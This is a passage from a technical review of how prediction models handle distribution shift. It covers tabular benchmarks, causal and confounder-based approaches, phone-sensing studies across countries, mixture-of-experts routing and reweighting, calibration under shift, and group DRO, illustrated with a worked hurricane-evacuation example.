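Of the 22 algorithms in WhyShift, 16 were meant to help with rare groups, unfair outcomes or unfamiliar populations, including group DRO and several other forms of worst-case training. None consistently beat ordinary tree ensembles, and the ranking of methods changed from one source-target pair to the next. The ensembles were among the best on the target in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy as other models between source and target, so their advantage was probably just a better fit to the source.

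*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a revised version of the study, concludes that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice between trees and neural networks, and the tuning, mattered more than how a method defined the worst case it trained for. A likely reason, according to Namkoong, is that worst-case training prepares a model for an imagined population, and the imagined populations in his tests did not resemble the real states. Using even a small set of target outcomes to choose the settings helped substantially. None of the 22 algorithms was a mixture of experts, so these results do not show whether routing would have done better.

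Results for transfer in general were less discouraging on a second benchmark. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, mainly from health, education, finance and public policy. Again, no method consistently beat the ordinary baselines. Some robust methods narrowed the gap between source and target, but also lowered accuracy in the source.

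The drops in accuracy varied widely. A tuned tree ensemble lost 34.5 points when predicting students' answers at new schools, but only 1.3 points when predicting income in a new region of the United States. On the food stamps task, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points in a new region even though eligibility rules differ between states, so different rules need not lead to many more errors. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant drop, so even these small losses come from tasks selected because accuracy fell.

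Several TableShift tasks leave a group of people, rather than a place, out of training and then test the model on that group. Performance fell by 14.5 points for predicting public health insurance across disability status, 4.5 for diabetes across race and 1.3 for unemployment across education levels. These results do not show how well a model predicts for a minority group that is present in training but rare, and part of each loss may arise because the new group is harder to predict.

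Unlike Liu and colleagues, Gardner and colleagues found a fairly strong linear relation between source and target accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81. Source accuracy and the change in the outcome's prevalence together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. These results don't show which kind of shift was responsible. Diabetes, for example, can become more common because the new population is older or because people of the same age have a higher risk, and the total number of cases could be the same either way. Gardner and colleagues did not set out to separate these two kinds of shift.

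### Causes, proxies and hidden confounders

One popular idea for transfer is to use only the causes of an outcome as inputs. The argument is that a cause should have the same effect everywhere, while other correlations may not hold. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 tasks, most of them from TableShift. For each task, they used published research to sort the inputs into clear causes, arguable causes and the rest. In the diabetes task, education, former smoking, sex and marital status counted as clear causes. Obesity was only an arguable cause, because diabetes and its treatment can also affect weight. High blood pressure was classed as a consequence.

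In all 16 tasks, models with every available input were more accurate than models restricted to causes, in both the source and the target. This is not very surprising, since the restriction discards a lot of information. In two intensive-care tasks, only five of the 7,491 inputs were clear causes. But the restricted models also lost at least as much accuracy from source to target, although they were expected to lose less. Adding known consequences of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy in the target. Training methods that search for stable causal relations performed about as well as standard models given only the causal inputs.

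The theory assumes that the data include every direct cause of the outcome and that the causal mechanism is the same in the new population. Nastl and Hardt do not think the theory is wrong, but they argue that tabular data about people are unlikely to meet these conditions.

Reddy and colleagues try to explain such results with hidden confounders, meaning unrecorded variables that influence both the inputs and the outcome. Suppose that stronger hurricane warnings make every household more inclined to leave, but states that often get strong warnings have also had more false alarms. Let x be the strength of a household's warning and m the average strength in its state, and suppose that the household's inclination to leave is

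$$y = x - 2m$$

Within any state, y rises by one for each extra unit of x. Between states, y falls as m rises, because a household with its state's average warning has x = m and y = −m. If the state averages are very different, a line fitted to all the households slopes downwards, and it would rank the households in a new state in reverse order. A model that also receives m can predict y correctly for every household.

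Reddy and colleagues simulated a problem of this kind. A regression on x alone learned the wrong direction, as did three methods built for transfer, including group DRO. Adding summary statistics of x, including its mean and quantiles, for each environment (a source of data, such as a state) recovered the right direction. Adding a recorded variable that was informative about the confounder improved the fit further.

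They also prove that when a hidden confounder shifts, the most informative predictions require learning relations specific to each environment as well as those that hold everywhere. Their other recommendation is to include proxies, variables that carry information about the confounder even if they don't cause the outcome. This would explain why Nastl and Hardt's models did better when their inputs included consequences of the outcome. Someone's blood pressure may reveal something about their diet or medical care that isn't recorded in the data. English proficiency in Puerto Rico may have helped in a similar way. A router that infers the hidden variable from the inputs would be another way to follow the advice.

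Reddy and colleagues report that hidden confounding is common in real benchmark tables, and that models which learn more environment-specific relations tend to be more accurate in both familiar and new environments. The second finding is a correlation, so more accurate models may just learn more relations of every kind. The simulation works only if a state's average has the same relation to its confounder in new states as in old ones, which a planner with data from two states could hardly check. The argument also leaves out cases where the environment carries sensitive information. Reddy and colleagues warn that environment-specific predictions could be unfair in those cases.

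### Inferring mood in eight countries

Phone data are closer to everyday behaviour than census tables, which record mostly slow-changing facts about people, and two studies have used phone data to compare countries. In *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues, 2022), 678 students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the UK reported their mood about 330,000 times in autumn 2020. An app recorded their movements, nearby wifi signals, app use and other phone activity. The researchers trained random forests, which also use many decision trees, to tell negative moods from neutral or positive ones.

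Each model's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen negative report as more likely to be negative than a randomly chosen report that is not negative. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

On people who were not in the training data, the models were barely better than guessing, even in the country where they were trained. They averaged 0.51 there, ranging from 0.41 in Denmark to 0.62 in Mexico. Models trained in one country and tested in others averaged between 0.46 and 0.55, and a model trained on all eight countries scored 0.52. Because the models did not predict well in their own countries, their poor results in other countries are not evidence that the same circumstances lead to different behaviour in different countries.

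The results changed when Meegahapola and colleagues put half of each test participant's reports into the training data. These partly personalised models averaged 0.85 in their own country, with scores from 0.78 to 0.98. When the rest of the training data came from a different country, they averaged 0.66 to 0.73. A single model trained on all eight countries scored 0.83, so pooling closed most of the gap. For a harder version with three levels of mood, the paper gives the pooled score as 0.79 in one table and 0.86 in another. Separate models averaged 0.84, so it isn't clear which did better.

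Pooling neighbouring countries had mixed effects. A partly personalised model for the three European countries scored 0.89, compared with 0.82 for Italy's own model, 0.83 for Denmark's and 0.91 for the UK's. The equivalent model for China, India and Mongolia scored 0.79, about the same as the Chinese and Indian models but below Mongolia's 0.85. Meegahapola and colleagues suggest that daily life is more alike in the European countries. They also caution that some samples were small; Mexico's 0.98, for example, comes from 20 participants.

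### Recognising daily activities in five countries

*Complex Daily Activities, Country-Level Diversity, and Smartphone Sensing* (Assi, Kun and colleagues, 2023) used similar phone data to recognise 12 activities, such as studying, eating, shopping and attending a class. The data came from 637 students in five of the same countries, and many of the same researchers took part, so the two studies are not fully independent.

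The next table gives the AUROC of their random forests. The "own country" models were trained on data from the country where they were tested, and the "four others" models on equal amounts of data from each of the other four countries. The partly personalised versions were also trained on some of the test participants' own data.

| Tested in | New people, own country | New people, four others | Partly personalised, own country | Partly personalised, four others |
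|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Mongolia | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| UK | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Denmark | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Paraguay | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

For people not in the training data, data from abroad were about as useful as local data everywhere except Italy. A model trained only in Italy, which supplied the most data, scored 0.69 in Denmark, 0.67 in the UK, and 0.62 in both Mongolia and Paraguay, matching or exceeding each country's own model. The test participants were not identical, so small differences mean little, but the amount of data seems to have mattered at least as much as its country of origin. This is evidence against the claim that one model always fails when it serves several populations.

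The partly personalised models give more support to that claim. A single model for all five countries scored 0.71, while the separate country models scored 0.79 to 0.89. Cutting every country's data to the same amount lowered the pooled score to 0.68. Assi and colleagues suspect that the pooled model averages over different behaviours. In Italy, Denmark and the UK, for instance, using health and fitness apps was a strong sign that someone was doing sport, but in Mongolia and Paraguay it was not. This looks like a conditional shift, but the reason may simply be that fewer students there use such apps.

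Even so, the pooled model ignored which country each report came from. A tree-based model given the country as an input could have learned to treat fitness apps differently in each one. Without that comparison, the low score may reflect the missing input rather than a limit of global models. Some of the losses in the "four others" column may also come from having less data, because Assi and colleagues cut each country's contribution to match the smallest dataset. They suggest that this could explain the low scores in Italy and Mongolia.

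Both phone studies compare whole countries and report no separate scores for women, older students or any other group within a country, so they can't show whether a pooled model does worst for a minority. They do suggest that country is a poor proxy for regime. In the mood study, adding some of a person's own reports raised the average score in the home country from 0.51 to 0.85, a bigger difference than any average gap between home and abroad. Some of that gain may come from reports made close together in time appearing in both the training and test data. But if most of the gain is real, people's past behaviour is more useful for routing than where they live.

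## How a router separates regimes, and what happens when their mix changes

Surveys rarely record which regime a household belongs to, so a mixture of experts uses its experts' errors to infer which households belong together. If one expert predicts a household's behaviour well and another predicts it badly, the household probably follows the first expert's rule.

### How credit turns into specialisation

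Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, express this idea with Bayes' rule. They treat the router's weight $g_k(x)$ as a prior, the probability that a case follows expert k's rule before anyone knows the outcome. Once the outcome y is known, the posterior probability is

$$h_k = \frac{g_k(x)\,P_k(y \mid x)}{\sum_j g_j(x)\,P_j(y \mid x)}$$

where $P_k(y \mid x)$ is the probability that expert k gave to the outcome that occurred. The posterior $h_k$ is the expert's share of the credit for the case, and the shares add up to one.

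Training uses these shares twice. Suppose that each expert is a linear rule with slopes $u_k$ and noise of variance 1, and that the router scores expert k by multiplying the inputs by weights $v_k$. Each step of gradient descent then changes them in proportion to

$$\Delta u_k \propto \sum_i h_k\,(y_i - f_k(x_i))\,x_i, \qquad \Delta v_k \propto \sum_i (h_k - g_k(x_i))\,x_i$$

where the credit $h_k$ is worked out separately for each case i. The first rule moves an expert towards the outcomes for which it has credit. The second raises the router's score for an expert on cases like those where its credit exceeded its weight.

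In the two-regime example, nine in ten households follow y = x (regime A) and the rest follow y = −x (regime B). Suppose the outcomes also include random noise of variance 1, and two experts are trained with a router that starts by giving each half the weight. Both experts first move toward the compromise slope of 0.8, which is close to regime A's slope because most of the data come from that regime. Suppose they reach slopes of 0.9 and 0.7. For a regime B household with x = 2 and y = −2, they predict 1.8 and 1.4. Both predictions are badly wrong, but the second is closer, so the second expert gets 81% of the credit. For a regime A household with x = 2 and y = 2, the credit is split almost evenly, 54% to 46%. The few B households therefore affect mainly the second expert, and their large errors make that effect strong, so its slope starts to fall.

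The process then reinforces itself. When the slopes have reached 1 and 0, the second expert gets 99.8% of the credit for the same B household, and the first expert gets 88% of the credit for the A household. If the two experts started with exactly the same slope, their credit would stay equal and they would never separate, so training starts from random values.

Jacobs and colleagues saw this sequence in their vowel experiment. All the experts first moved towards the boundary that a single expert would learn from all four vowels. They diverged only after some began to receive more error from one pair of vowels than from the other. Each run used four or eight experts, and only two or three ended with more than negligible weight.

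Another way to train a mixture is expectation-maximisation, or EM, which alternates between computing everyone's credit and refitting the router and the experts separately. Fruytier, Mokhtari and Sanghavi (2024), in *Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM*, analyse a case with two opposite slopes, as in the planners' example. The new slope is simply the average of

$$(h_A - h_B)\,x\,y$$

over all households. One with full credit for A contributes xy, and one with full credit for B contributes −xy. If the credit is right, both are x² on average, and the estimate is 1. Fruytier and colleagues prove fast convergence to the true slopes, provided that the starting values are close enough and the rules stand out enough from the noise. On synthetic data and small real datasets, EM converged faster than gradient descent and reached better accuracy.

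### Why a single network can fail where a mixture succeeds

Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, prove that training can succeed with separate experts where it fails with a single network. In their setting, each cluster of cases has its own nonlinear rule, and a further component affects all the clusters in directions that cancel out across them. A single network receives conflicting gradients from the clusters and provably fails to detect the cluster structure.

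In the mixture, experts start from different random values, and each becomes slightly better at one cluster. Because of this early specialisation, a single gradient step on the router is enough to send cases to suitable experts. The experts then start afresh and learn their clusters' rules in full.

The proof needs favourable conditions. Training runs in separate phases, with the router held fixed while the experts learn. All clusters are equally common, so the theorem doesn't cover a rare one. Each cluster's inputs are also centred on a different point, so the router can use them to tell the clusters apart, which it couldn't do with the warnings in the planners' example.

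The router's input can also determine how it divides the cases. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, trained mixtures to recognise ten vowels from the same 75 speakers. The router divided the vowels roughly by tongue position when it received only the sound measurements, but divided the speakers into groups when it received their identity. In a typical run with speaker identity, one expert took 84% of the men and another took 87% of the children, while the women were spread over several experts.

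The mixtures also beat single networks given the same information. On new speakers, with only the sound measurements as input, the error was 15.1% for the mixture and 23.3% for the single network. When both also received each speaker's category (man, woman or child), the errors were 13.5% and 18.4%. The comparison did not control for model size, and at least one mixture started with about three times as many parameters as the single network it was compared with, although many of its experts dropped out during training.

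The mixture trained with speaker identities had no identity code for a new speaker, so Nowlan and Hinton used one recording of each of three vowels to choose that speaker's expert. The chosen experts misclassified only 6.4% of the new speakers' remaining recordings. Like the phone studies, this result suggests that a little of a person's past data can be a very good routing signal.

### A signal that is right nine times in ten

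Suppose the planners' survey asks whether people trust official warnings, and the answer correctly indicates a household's regime 90% of the time in each regime. The router takes this answer as input, and the two experts have learned slopes of 1 and −1.

The router's weights stop changing when, for each answer, an expert's weight equals its average credit. That average depends on how common the regimes are. Of 1,000 source households, 900 follow A and 100 follow B. The signal names A for 810 of the first group and 10 of the second, so a household with this answer has a 98.8% chance of following A. It names B for 90 households of each kind, so a household with this answer could equally well follow either. The blended slopes are therefore

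$$0.988 - 0.012 \approx 0.98 \;\;(\text{signal A}), \qquad 0.5 - 0.5 = 0 \;\;(\text{signal B})$$

Most B households now get a slope of 0 and an error of 1. The one in ten whose signal is wrong get a slope of 0.98 and an error of about 3.9. The table gives the resulting squared errors, excluding the noise no model could predict.

| Model | Regime A | Regime B | Average, 90/10 source | Average, 50/50 target |
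|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single slope | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| Router fitted to the source | 0.10 | 1.29 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Router updated to the target's mix | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Routing cuts the minority's error by 60% and raises the majority's slightly. But regime B's error is still higher than the 1.00 it would get from a model that didn't use the warnings. The experts are perfect, so all of this error comes from the router's uncertainty. Part of that uncertainty is specific to the source population, where a signal for B is wrong half the time only because A households are so common.

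In a target with equal numbers of each regime, a household whose signal indicates B has a 90% chance of following B. The right slopes are 0.8 and −0.8, and the error is 0.36 for both regimes. Switching to these slopes raises the original majority's error from 0.10 to 0.36 but cuts the target's average error by almost half.

When the regimes have equal shares and the signal is correct with probability q, an updated router has an error of 4q(1 − q) in each regime. The error is 1 if the signal is no better than a coin toss, 0.36 if it is correct 90% of the time, and 0.04 if it is correct 99% of the time. No training method can reduce this error without better inputs to the router.

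A single regression that receives the warning, the signal and their product can match the source-fitted router exactly, learning the same slopes of 0.98 and 0. If the planners knew the regimes of the source households, they could even adapt the regression to the new mix by retraining it with each B household counted nine times as heavily as each A household. The mixture's practical advantage is that it stores the two rules separately from the shares, so a user can change the shares without retraining.

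### Experts that match the regimes

This advantage depends on having experts that match the regimes. Two experts with slopes of 0.98 and 0, and a router that sends each household to one of them according to its signal, would give the same source predictions as experts with slopes of 1 and −1, so those predictions can't be used to tell the two mixtures apart. In the 50/50 target, however, households whose signal names B need a slope of −0.8, and no weighted average of 0.98 and 0 is negative. The first mixture fails there because it has sorted households by signal instead of by regime.

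Which experts emerge depends on the loss. Jacobs and colleagues point out that earlier mixtures minimised the squared error of the blended prediction. Each expert then learned to correct whatever error the others left, so many experts contributed to every case. They replaced this loss with

$$-\log \sum_k g_k(x)\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(y - f_k(x))^2}$$

Under this loss, each expert has to predict the whole outcome, and its update is weighted by the credit $h_k$. In the planners' example, when the signal indicates B, the outcomes fall around two lines with opposite slopes. Two experts with slopes 1 and −1 fit these outcomes better than a single expert whose line runs between them, even though the average prediction is the same.

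This help disappears for yes-or-no outcomes such as evacuation, because the loss depends only on the blended probability. A 50% chance of leaving fits the data equally well whether it comes from experts at 80% and 20% or from two experts at 50%. To separate the regimes, the modeller has to restrict the form of the router and the experts, or find extra variables.

### Updating the router to a new mix

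Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the correction for the router. If $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are regime k's shares of the source and the target, the new weight is

$$g_k^{\text{target}}(x) = \frac{g_k(x)\,\beta_k/\alpha_k}{\sum_j g_j(x)\,\beta_j/\alpha_j}$$

For the planners, the formula multiplies A's weight by 0.5/0.9 and B's by 0.5/0.1, then rescales the two weights to add up to one. If a household's signal indicates B, its weights change from 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B to 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The formula assumes that each regime has the same input distribution and the same rule in both places.

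The planners can estimate the new shares without seeing a single evacuation decision. If β is B's share of the target, the proportion of signals naming B is

$$0.1(1 - \beta) + 0.9\beta = 0.1 + 0.8\beta$$

In the source this is 18%. If it is 50% in the target, β must be 50%. With 400 target households, the standard error of that estimate is about three percentage points. If the signal were right only 60% of the time, the standard error would be more than 12 points, so a weak signal makes it hard to estimate the mix as well as to place an individual household. The estimate is also wrong if people in the new state answer the trust question differently for reasons unrelated to their regime.

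For a softmax router, the correction adds a constant, $\log(\beta_k/\alpha_k)$, to each expert's score. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) shows that a constant of this kind can change how much each expert is used but does not change the contrast between groups of cases. In the example, the odds of regime B are 81 times as high when the signal indicates B as when it indicates A, both before and after the update. Reweighting corrects the regime frequencies the router uses but does not improve its ability to tell the regimes apart.

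Researchers also adjust routers during use without estimating any shares. *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025) does this in a language model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and reports that the router grows more confident over successive steps. Greater confidence is weak evidence of better routing, because a correct update can also make a router less confident. For the planners, the correct update raises the router's top weight from 0.5 to 0.9 for one signal but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.9 for the other.

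### Finding regimes through proxies and concepts

So far the planners have known how accurate the signal is. If nobody recorded the regimes even in the source data, the planners have to infer that accuracy too. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that this is possible when the source data contain two variables besides the inputs and outcomes. The target data only need to contain the inputs.

The first variable is a proxy, a noisy indicator of the subgroup that is unrelated to everything else once the subgroup is known. The paper's example is a patient's region as a proxy for income. The second is a concept, a variable through which the inputs have their whole effect on the outcome within each subgroup. For example, raw test results might affect a diagnosis only through a doctor's summary of them. For the planners, the concept could be how much danger a household perceives, provided that warnings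 affect its decision only through that perception.

When all the variables are categorical, the method compares two tables. The first records how often each input category occurs with each proxy category among source cases with a given concept. The second does the same for only those cases that also had a particular outcome. Within a subgroup, neither the input nor the proxy affects the outcome once the concept is known, so the second table is the first with each subgroup's contribution scaled by its outcome rate. A standard matrix calculation called eigendecomposition separates these contributions and gives the proxy's distribution in each subgroup. The method requires that the inputs and the proxy each have at least as many categories as there are subgroups, and that the subgroups' outcome rates differ.

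Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the approach in simulations where one subgroup's share rose from 10% in the source to 90% in the target. An ordinary model's AUROC was 0.96 in the source and 0.69 in the target. Correcting the model as if the change were a covariate shift lowered its target AUROC to 0.33. A neural network built around the assumed relations between the variables reached 0.81, and the same correction reached 0.92 when the subgroups were known. A similar network without that structure scored 0.67, no better than the ordinary model. The gain came from assumptions that nobody can test directly, because the subgroups are hidden. When the proxy was very noisy, the version based on eigendecomposition did worse than the unadapted model.

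Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, do without the concept. They assign a separate expert to each value of the hidden confounder. For training, they need either a proxy or inputs from several sources, only one of which must have recorded outcomes.

Four assumptions make the hidden variable recoverable. It takes a limited number of values, and all of those found in the target also occur in the source. The proxy is unrelated to the inputs once the hidden variable is known. Its distributions under the different hidden values are distinct enough that none is a combination of the others. Finally, each hidden value has some inputs that make it more likely than not, with a probability of at least η > ½. The error in recovering the hidden variable is then at most of the order of

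$$\frac{1-\eta}{2\eta-1}$$

The planners' example narrowly fails the last condition, because a household whose signal indicates B has only a 50% chance of following B in the source. A second, independent signal of the same quality would help. If both signals indicate B, the household has a 90% chance of following it. Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 as the number of informative inputs grows.

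Their algorithm first trains a network to predict the proxy from the inputs through a layer with one unit per hidden value. That layer's output becomes the router. The algorithm then trains the experts, which share every layer except the last because a rare regime may have too few cases to train a whole network. At deployment, it estimates the new shares from unlabelled target inputs, as the planners did, and reweights the router while keeping the experts fixed.

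Prashant and colleagues tested this on five prediction tasks from the US census survey. In the first three rows of the table, one group made up 5% of the training data and 95% of the target data, so the target score nearly equals the accuracy on that group. In the other two rows, the training sets mixed California with Puerto Rico, South Dakota or both, and Puerto Ricans made up 90% of the target data.

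| Task | Hidden variable | Average-loss training | Best of seven baselines | Reweighted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Public insurance | Age | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Long commute | State | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
| Income | State | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Moving house | State | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.8% |

The mixture came first on every task, even though group DRO and two other baselines were given the hidden variable during training. But its leads on employment and moving house are within the variation between runs. The largest lead, on long commutes, came with a synthetic proxy, as did the lead on public insurance. On employment, where the proxies were real (public insurance and independent living), the mixture beat the best baseline by 0.7 points. None of the baselines is a mixture with a fixed router, so the scores don't show how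 much of the benefit comes from having experts and how much from reweighting them.

A later test was less favourable. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, applied the method to simulated data in which the hidden variable was continuous and the proxy divided it into coarse bins. At all five sizes of shift, the method had a larger error than a model fitted to a few target cases with known outcomes. At the largest shift, its squared error was 0.47, compared with 0.28 for the other model. The test was hard for the method, which was designed for a limited number of distinct regimes and had no target outcomes to learn from. However, people's distrust of officials may well vary by degree, as the hidden variable did in this test.

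Rahiminasab and colleagues propose a method for proxies that can't distinguish every hidden value. They group the values that the proxy can't tell apart, and prove that the right predictions for the target can still be recovered if the sources mix these groups in sufficiently different proportions. With some target outcomes and a strategy for choosing which cases to collect proxies for, their method cut the error at the largest shift to 0.22. The planners would still have a problem if two regimes produced the same survey answers but responded differently to warnings, and their relative shares varied from state to state, because the proxy couldn't show which of the two had become more common.

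### Calibrated experts and miscalibrated mixtures

Planners who book buses need the model to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often households actually leave. In *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift*, Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026) prove that calibrating each expert separately is enough to keep the whole model calibrated under hard routing for a broad class of shifts, but not under soft routing.

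Suppose the router can recognise two equally common kinds of household. One kind leaves 80% of the time and the other 20%. Hard routing sends each kind to its own expert. Calibrated experts predict 80% and 20%, and these predictions stay correct however common each kind becomes.

Now let the router give 90% of the weight to one expert and 10% to the other. Each expert sees a mixture of both kinds in those proportions. The first is calibrated on the cases it sees if it predicts

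$$0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 74\%$$

and the second if it predicts 26%. For the first kind of household, the blend is 0.9 × 74% + 0.1 × 26%, or about 69%, when 80% actually leave. For the second kind it is about 31%, when 20% leave. In the source the two errors cancel, so the average prediction is correct. In a target where nine in ten households are of the first kind, the model predicts that 65% will leave, and 74% do.

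Training the whole mixture on its blended predictions could fix this example, but a subtler version of the problem would remain. Different combinations of weights and expert predictions can give the same final probability. Say two combinations both produce 70%, but the true rates are 80% for the first and 60% for the second. If they are equally common, the model looks calibrated. If the second grows to three quarters of these cases, only 65% of them leave. Wong and colleagues prove that a soft mixture stays calibrated under every such change only if its predictions are correct for each combination separately.

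The guarantee for hard routing also requires outcomes to keep the same frequency for each expert and predicted probability. A shift in the mix of hidden regimes violates this condition. For example, suppose keen households leave 80% of the time and reluctant ones 20%, with the same 90/10 source and survey signal as before. A hard router that sorts by the signal, with calibrated experts, predicts 79% when the signal says keen and 50% when it says reluctant. In a 50/50 target, the true rates are 74% and 26%. So hard routing protects the planners when recognisable kinds of household become more or less common, but not when the mix of regimes changes within each kind.

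To make soft mixtures more reliable, Wong and colleagues change the training loss. In each small batch of cases, they weight case i by

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda L_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda L_j}}$$

where $L_i$ is the loss of the blended prediction and λ sets how strongly the weights favour cases with high losses. Every case keeps some weight. A high loss is only a stand-in for bad routing, because some cases are hard for any model. A second version therefore adds the weighted loss to the ordinary average, and calculates it only on cases where the experts disagree strongly or the best expert beats the blend.

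They tested mixtures of four experts on photographs, drawings and online comments. The table covers three difficult test sets: photographs whose content people disagreed about, sketches in a style absent from the training data, and comments that mention demographic groups. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Photos: accuracy | Photos: calibration error | Sketches: accuracy | Sketches: calibration error | Comments: accuracy | Comments: calibration error |
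|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 64.8% | 27.6 | 63.7% | 21.7 | 86.7% | 10.5 |
| Ordinary mixture | 63.7% | 28.1 | 66.7% | 18.3 | 86.6% | 10.8 |
| Mixture with calibrated experts | 63.7% | 26.2 | 66.7% | 19.0 | 86.6% | 10.1 |
| Reweighted, all cases | 61.2% | 7.4 | 66.6% | 3.3 | 86.8% | 3.7 |
| Reweighted, selected cases | 62.4% | 12.2 | 67.0% | 6.5 | 86.9% | 4.0 |

Calibrating the experts separately made little difference, as one would expect from the theory, while reweighting reduced the calibration error substantially. The loss in accuracy varied. On paintings, another style left out of training, reweighting all cases lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 69.2%. On the full set of photographs, reweighting all cases raised the calibration error from 5.5 points to 9.0, whereas selective reweighting lowered it to 1.3.

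The ordinary mixture was hardly better than the single classifier except on sketches, so routing alone helped little here. The comparison also lacks a single classifier trained with the same reweighting. Some of the improvement may not come from routing, because putting more weight on badly predicted cases could make any overconfident model more cautious.

### A missing regime or a changed rule

Reweighting can only redistribute weight among existing experts. If the target has a regime that the source lacked, its source share is zero and the ratio β/α is undefined. In practice, this problem may go unnoticed. Suppose everybody in a new state ignores official warnings, so y = 0, and half of them give each answer to the trust question. The planners would estimate an even mixture of A and B, exactly as in the earlier target. The updated router would then apply slopes of 0.8 and −0.8 to people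 whose true slope is 0. Its error would be 0.64, while a model that did not use the warnings would have no error.

The rule an expert has learned can also become wrong. After several false alarms, regime A households might stop responding to warnings, even though their share of the population and their survey answers stay the same. An estimate based on inputs alone would find no shift, and the router would keep sending these households to an expert whose rule no longer holds.

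If outcomes from the target are available, a router can at least learn which experts have become unreliable. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated four experts with different amounts of random error and swapped the error levels of two of them partway through training. An ordinary router ended with a loss of 0.154, compared with 0.073 for one that also tracked each expert's recent errors. The router that tracked errors began to favour the newly accurate expert within 20 training steps. Tracking errors works only if some expert still predicts well and outcomes arrive quickly, but the planners would not learn who had left until after the storm.

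## Training for the worst-off group, with and without experts

Analysts can also keep the model as it is, without a router, and change the loss so that errors on a small group count more during training. This is much simpler than building a mixture of experts, so anyone who credits experts with helping a minority group should first check how much changing the loss alone would have helped.

### Group DRO and reweighting

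With group DRO, training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g} q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the mean loss in group g, and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. For any given θ, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so this amounts to minimising the worst group's loss. In practice the weights move gradually. In the version used by Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, each weight starts at the group's share of the training data. Every training step then applies

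$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

and adjusts θ to reduce the weighted loss. The step size η controls how fast weight moves towards groups with high losses.

Minimizing average loss gives the planners a single slope of 0.8, with errors of 0.04 in regime A and 3.24 in regime B. With η = 0.5, one update raises B's weight from 10% to 35%. Refitting the slope with these weights lowers it to 0.29. A second update and refit bring B's weight to almost 50% and the slope to 0.01. Training settles at a slope of zero, with an error of 1 in both regimes, because any other slope gives a larger error in one of them.

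So group DRO can't fit two opposite rules with a model that can express only one. It does much better against shortcuts, because a rule based on the bird instead of the background works in every group. It is also more useful when the model can express both rules. If the slope can depend on the survey answer that identifies a household's regime correctly 90% of the time, minimising the worse regime's error gives slopes of 0.8 and −0.8. The table shows the error in the worse-off regime.

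| Model | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| One slope for everybody | 3.24 | 1.00 |
| Slope depends on the survey answer | 1.29 | 0.36 |

Each change helps by itself, but the planners need both to beat a model that doesn't use warnings. The slopes in the last cell match the router's slopes after its update to a 50/50 target, and group DRO finds them without any target data. The drawback is that the average source error rises from 0.22 to 0.36.

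Reweighting, which is simpler still, multiplies each case's loss by a fixed factor, the inverse of its group's size, so that every group counts equally. Resampling has a similar effect by drawing cases from each group equally often. Group DRO instead keeps raising a group's weight while its loss is the highest. This helps when the group is hard to learn, but the extra weight is wasted when the group's outcomes are just noisier, because no model can remove the error caused by noise.

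Both methods need a group label for every training case, though not for the cases they later predict. Analysts usually also want labels on the validation data, which they hold back to choose settings. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, need fewer labels because they train a classifier on a small labelled set to guess each case's group, such as the background of a picture. They then count each case's loss towards each possible group in proportion to the classifier's probabilities, much as a soft router shares a case among experts.

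With labels on the validation data only, their method scored 91.0% in the worst group of the bird pictures, against 90.7% for group DRO with every picture labelled. On the celebrity portraits it scored 90.0% against 88.7%, and it still reached 89.4% with labels on about 1,000 portraits. These differences could be due to chance, but the method needs far fewer labels. This advantage depends on the group being visible in the input, which is true of a picture's background but may not be true of a household's distrust of officials.

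A small group's training cases may also represent the group poorly. Konti and colleagues therefore train for a worst case within each group as well, by altering the training cases to raise their loss, with a penalty on large alterations. *Domain Adaptation Targeting Heterogeneous and Imbalanced Subgroups* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical corrections, not experts, to adapt models to small, dissimilar subgroups in a target population without recorded outcomes.

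### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

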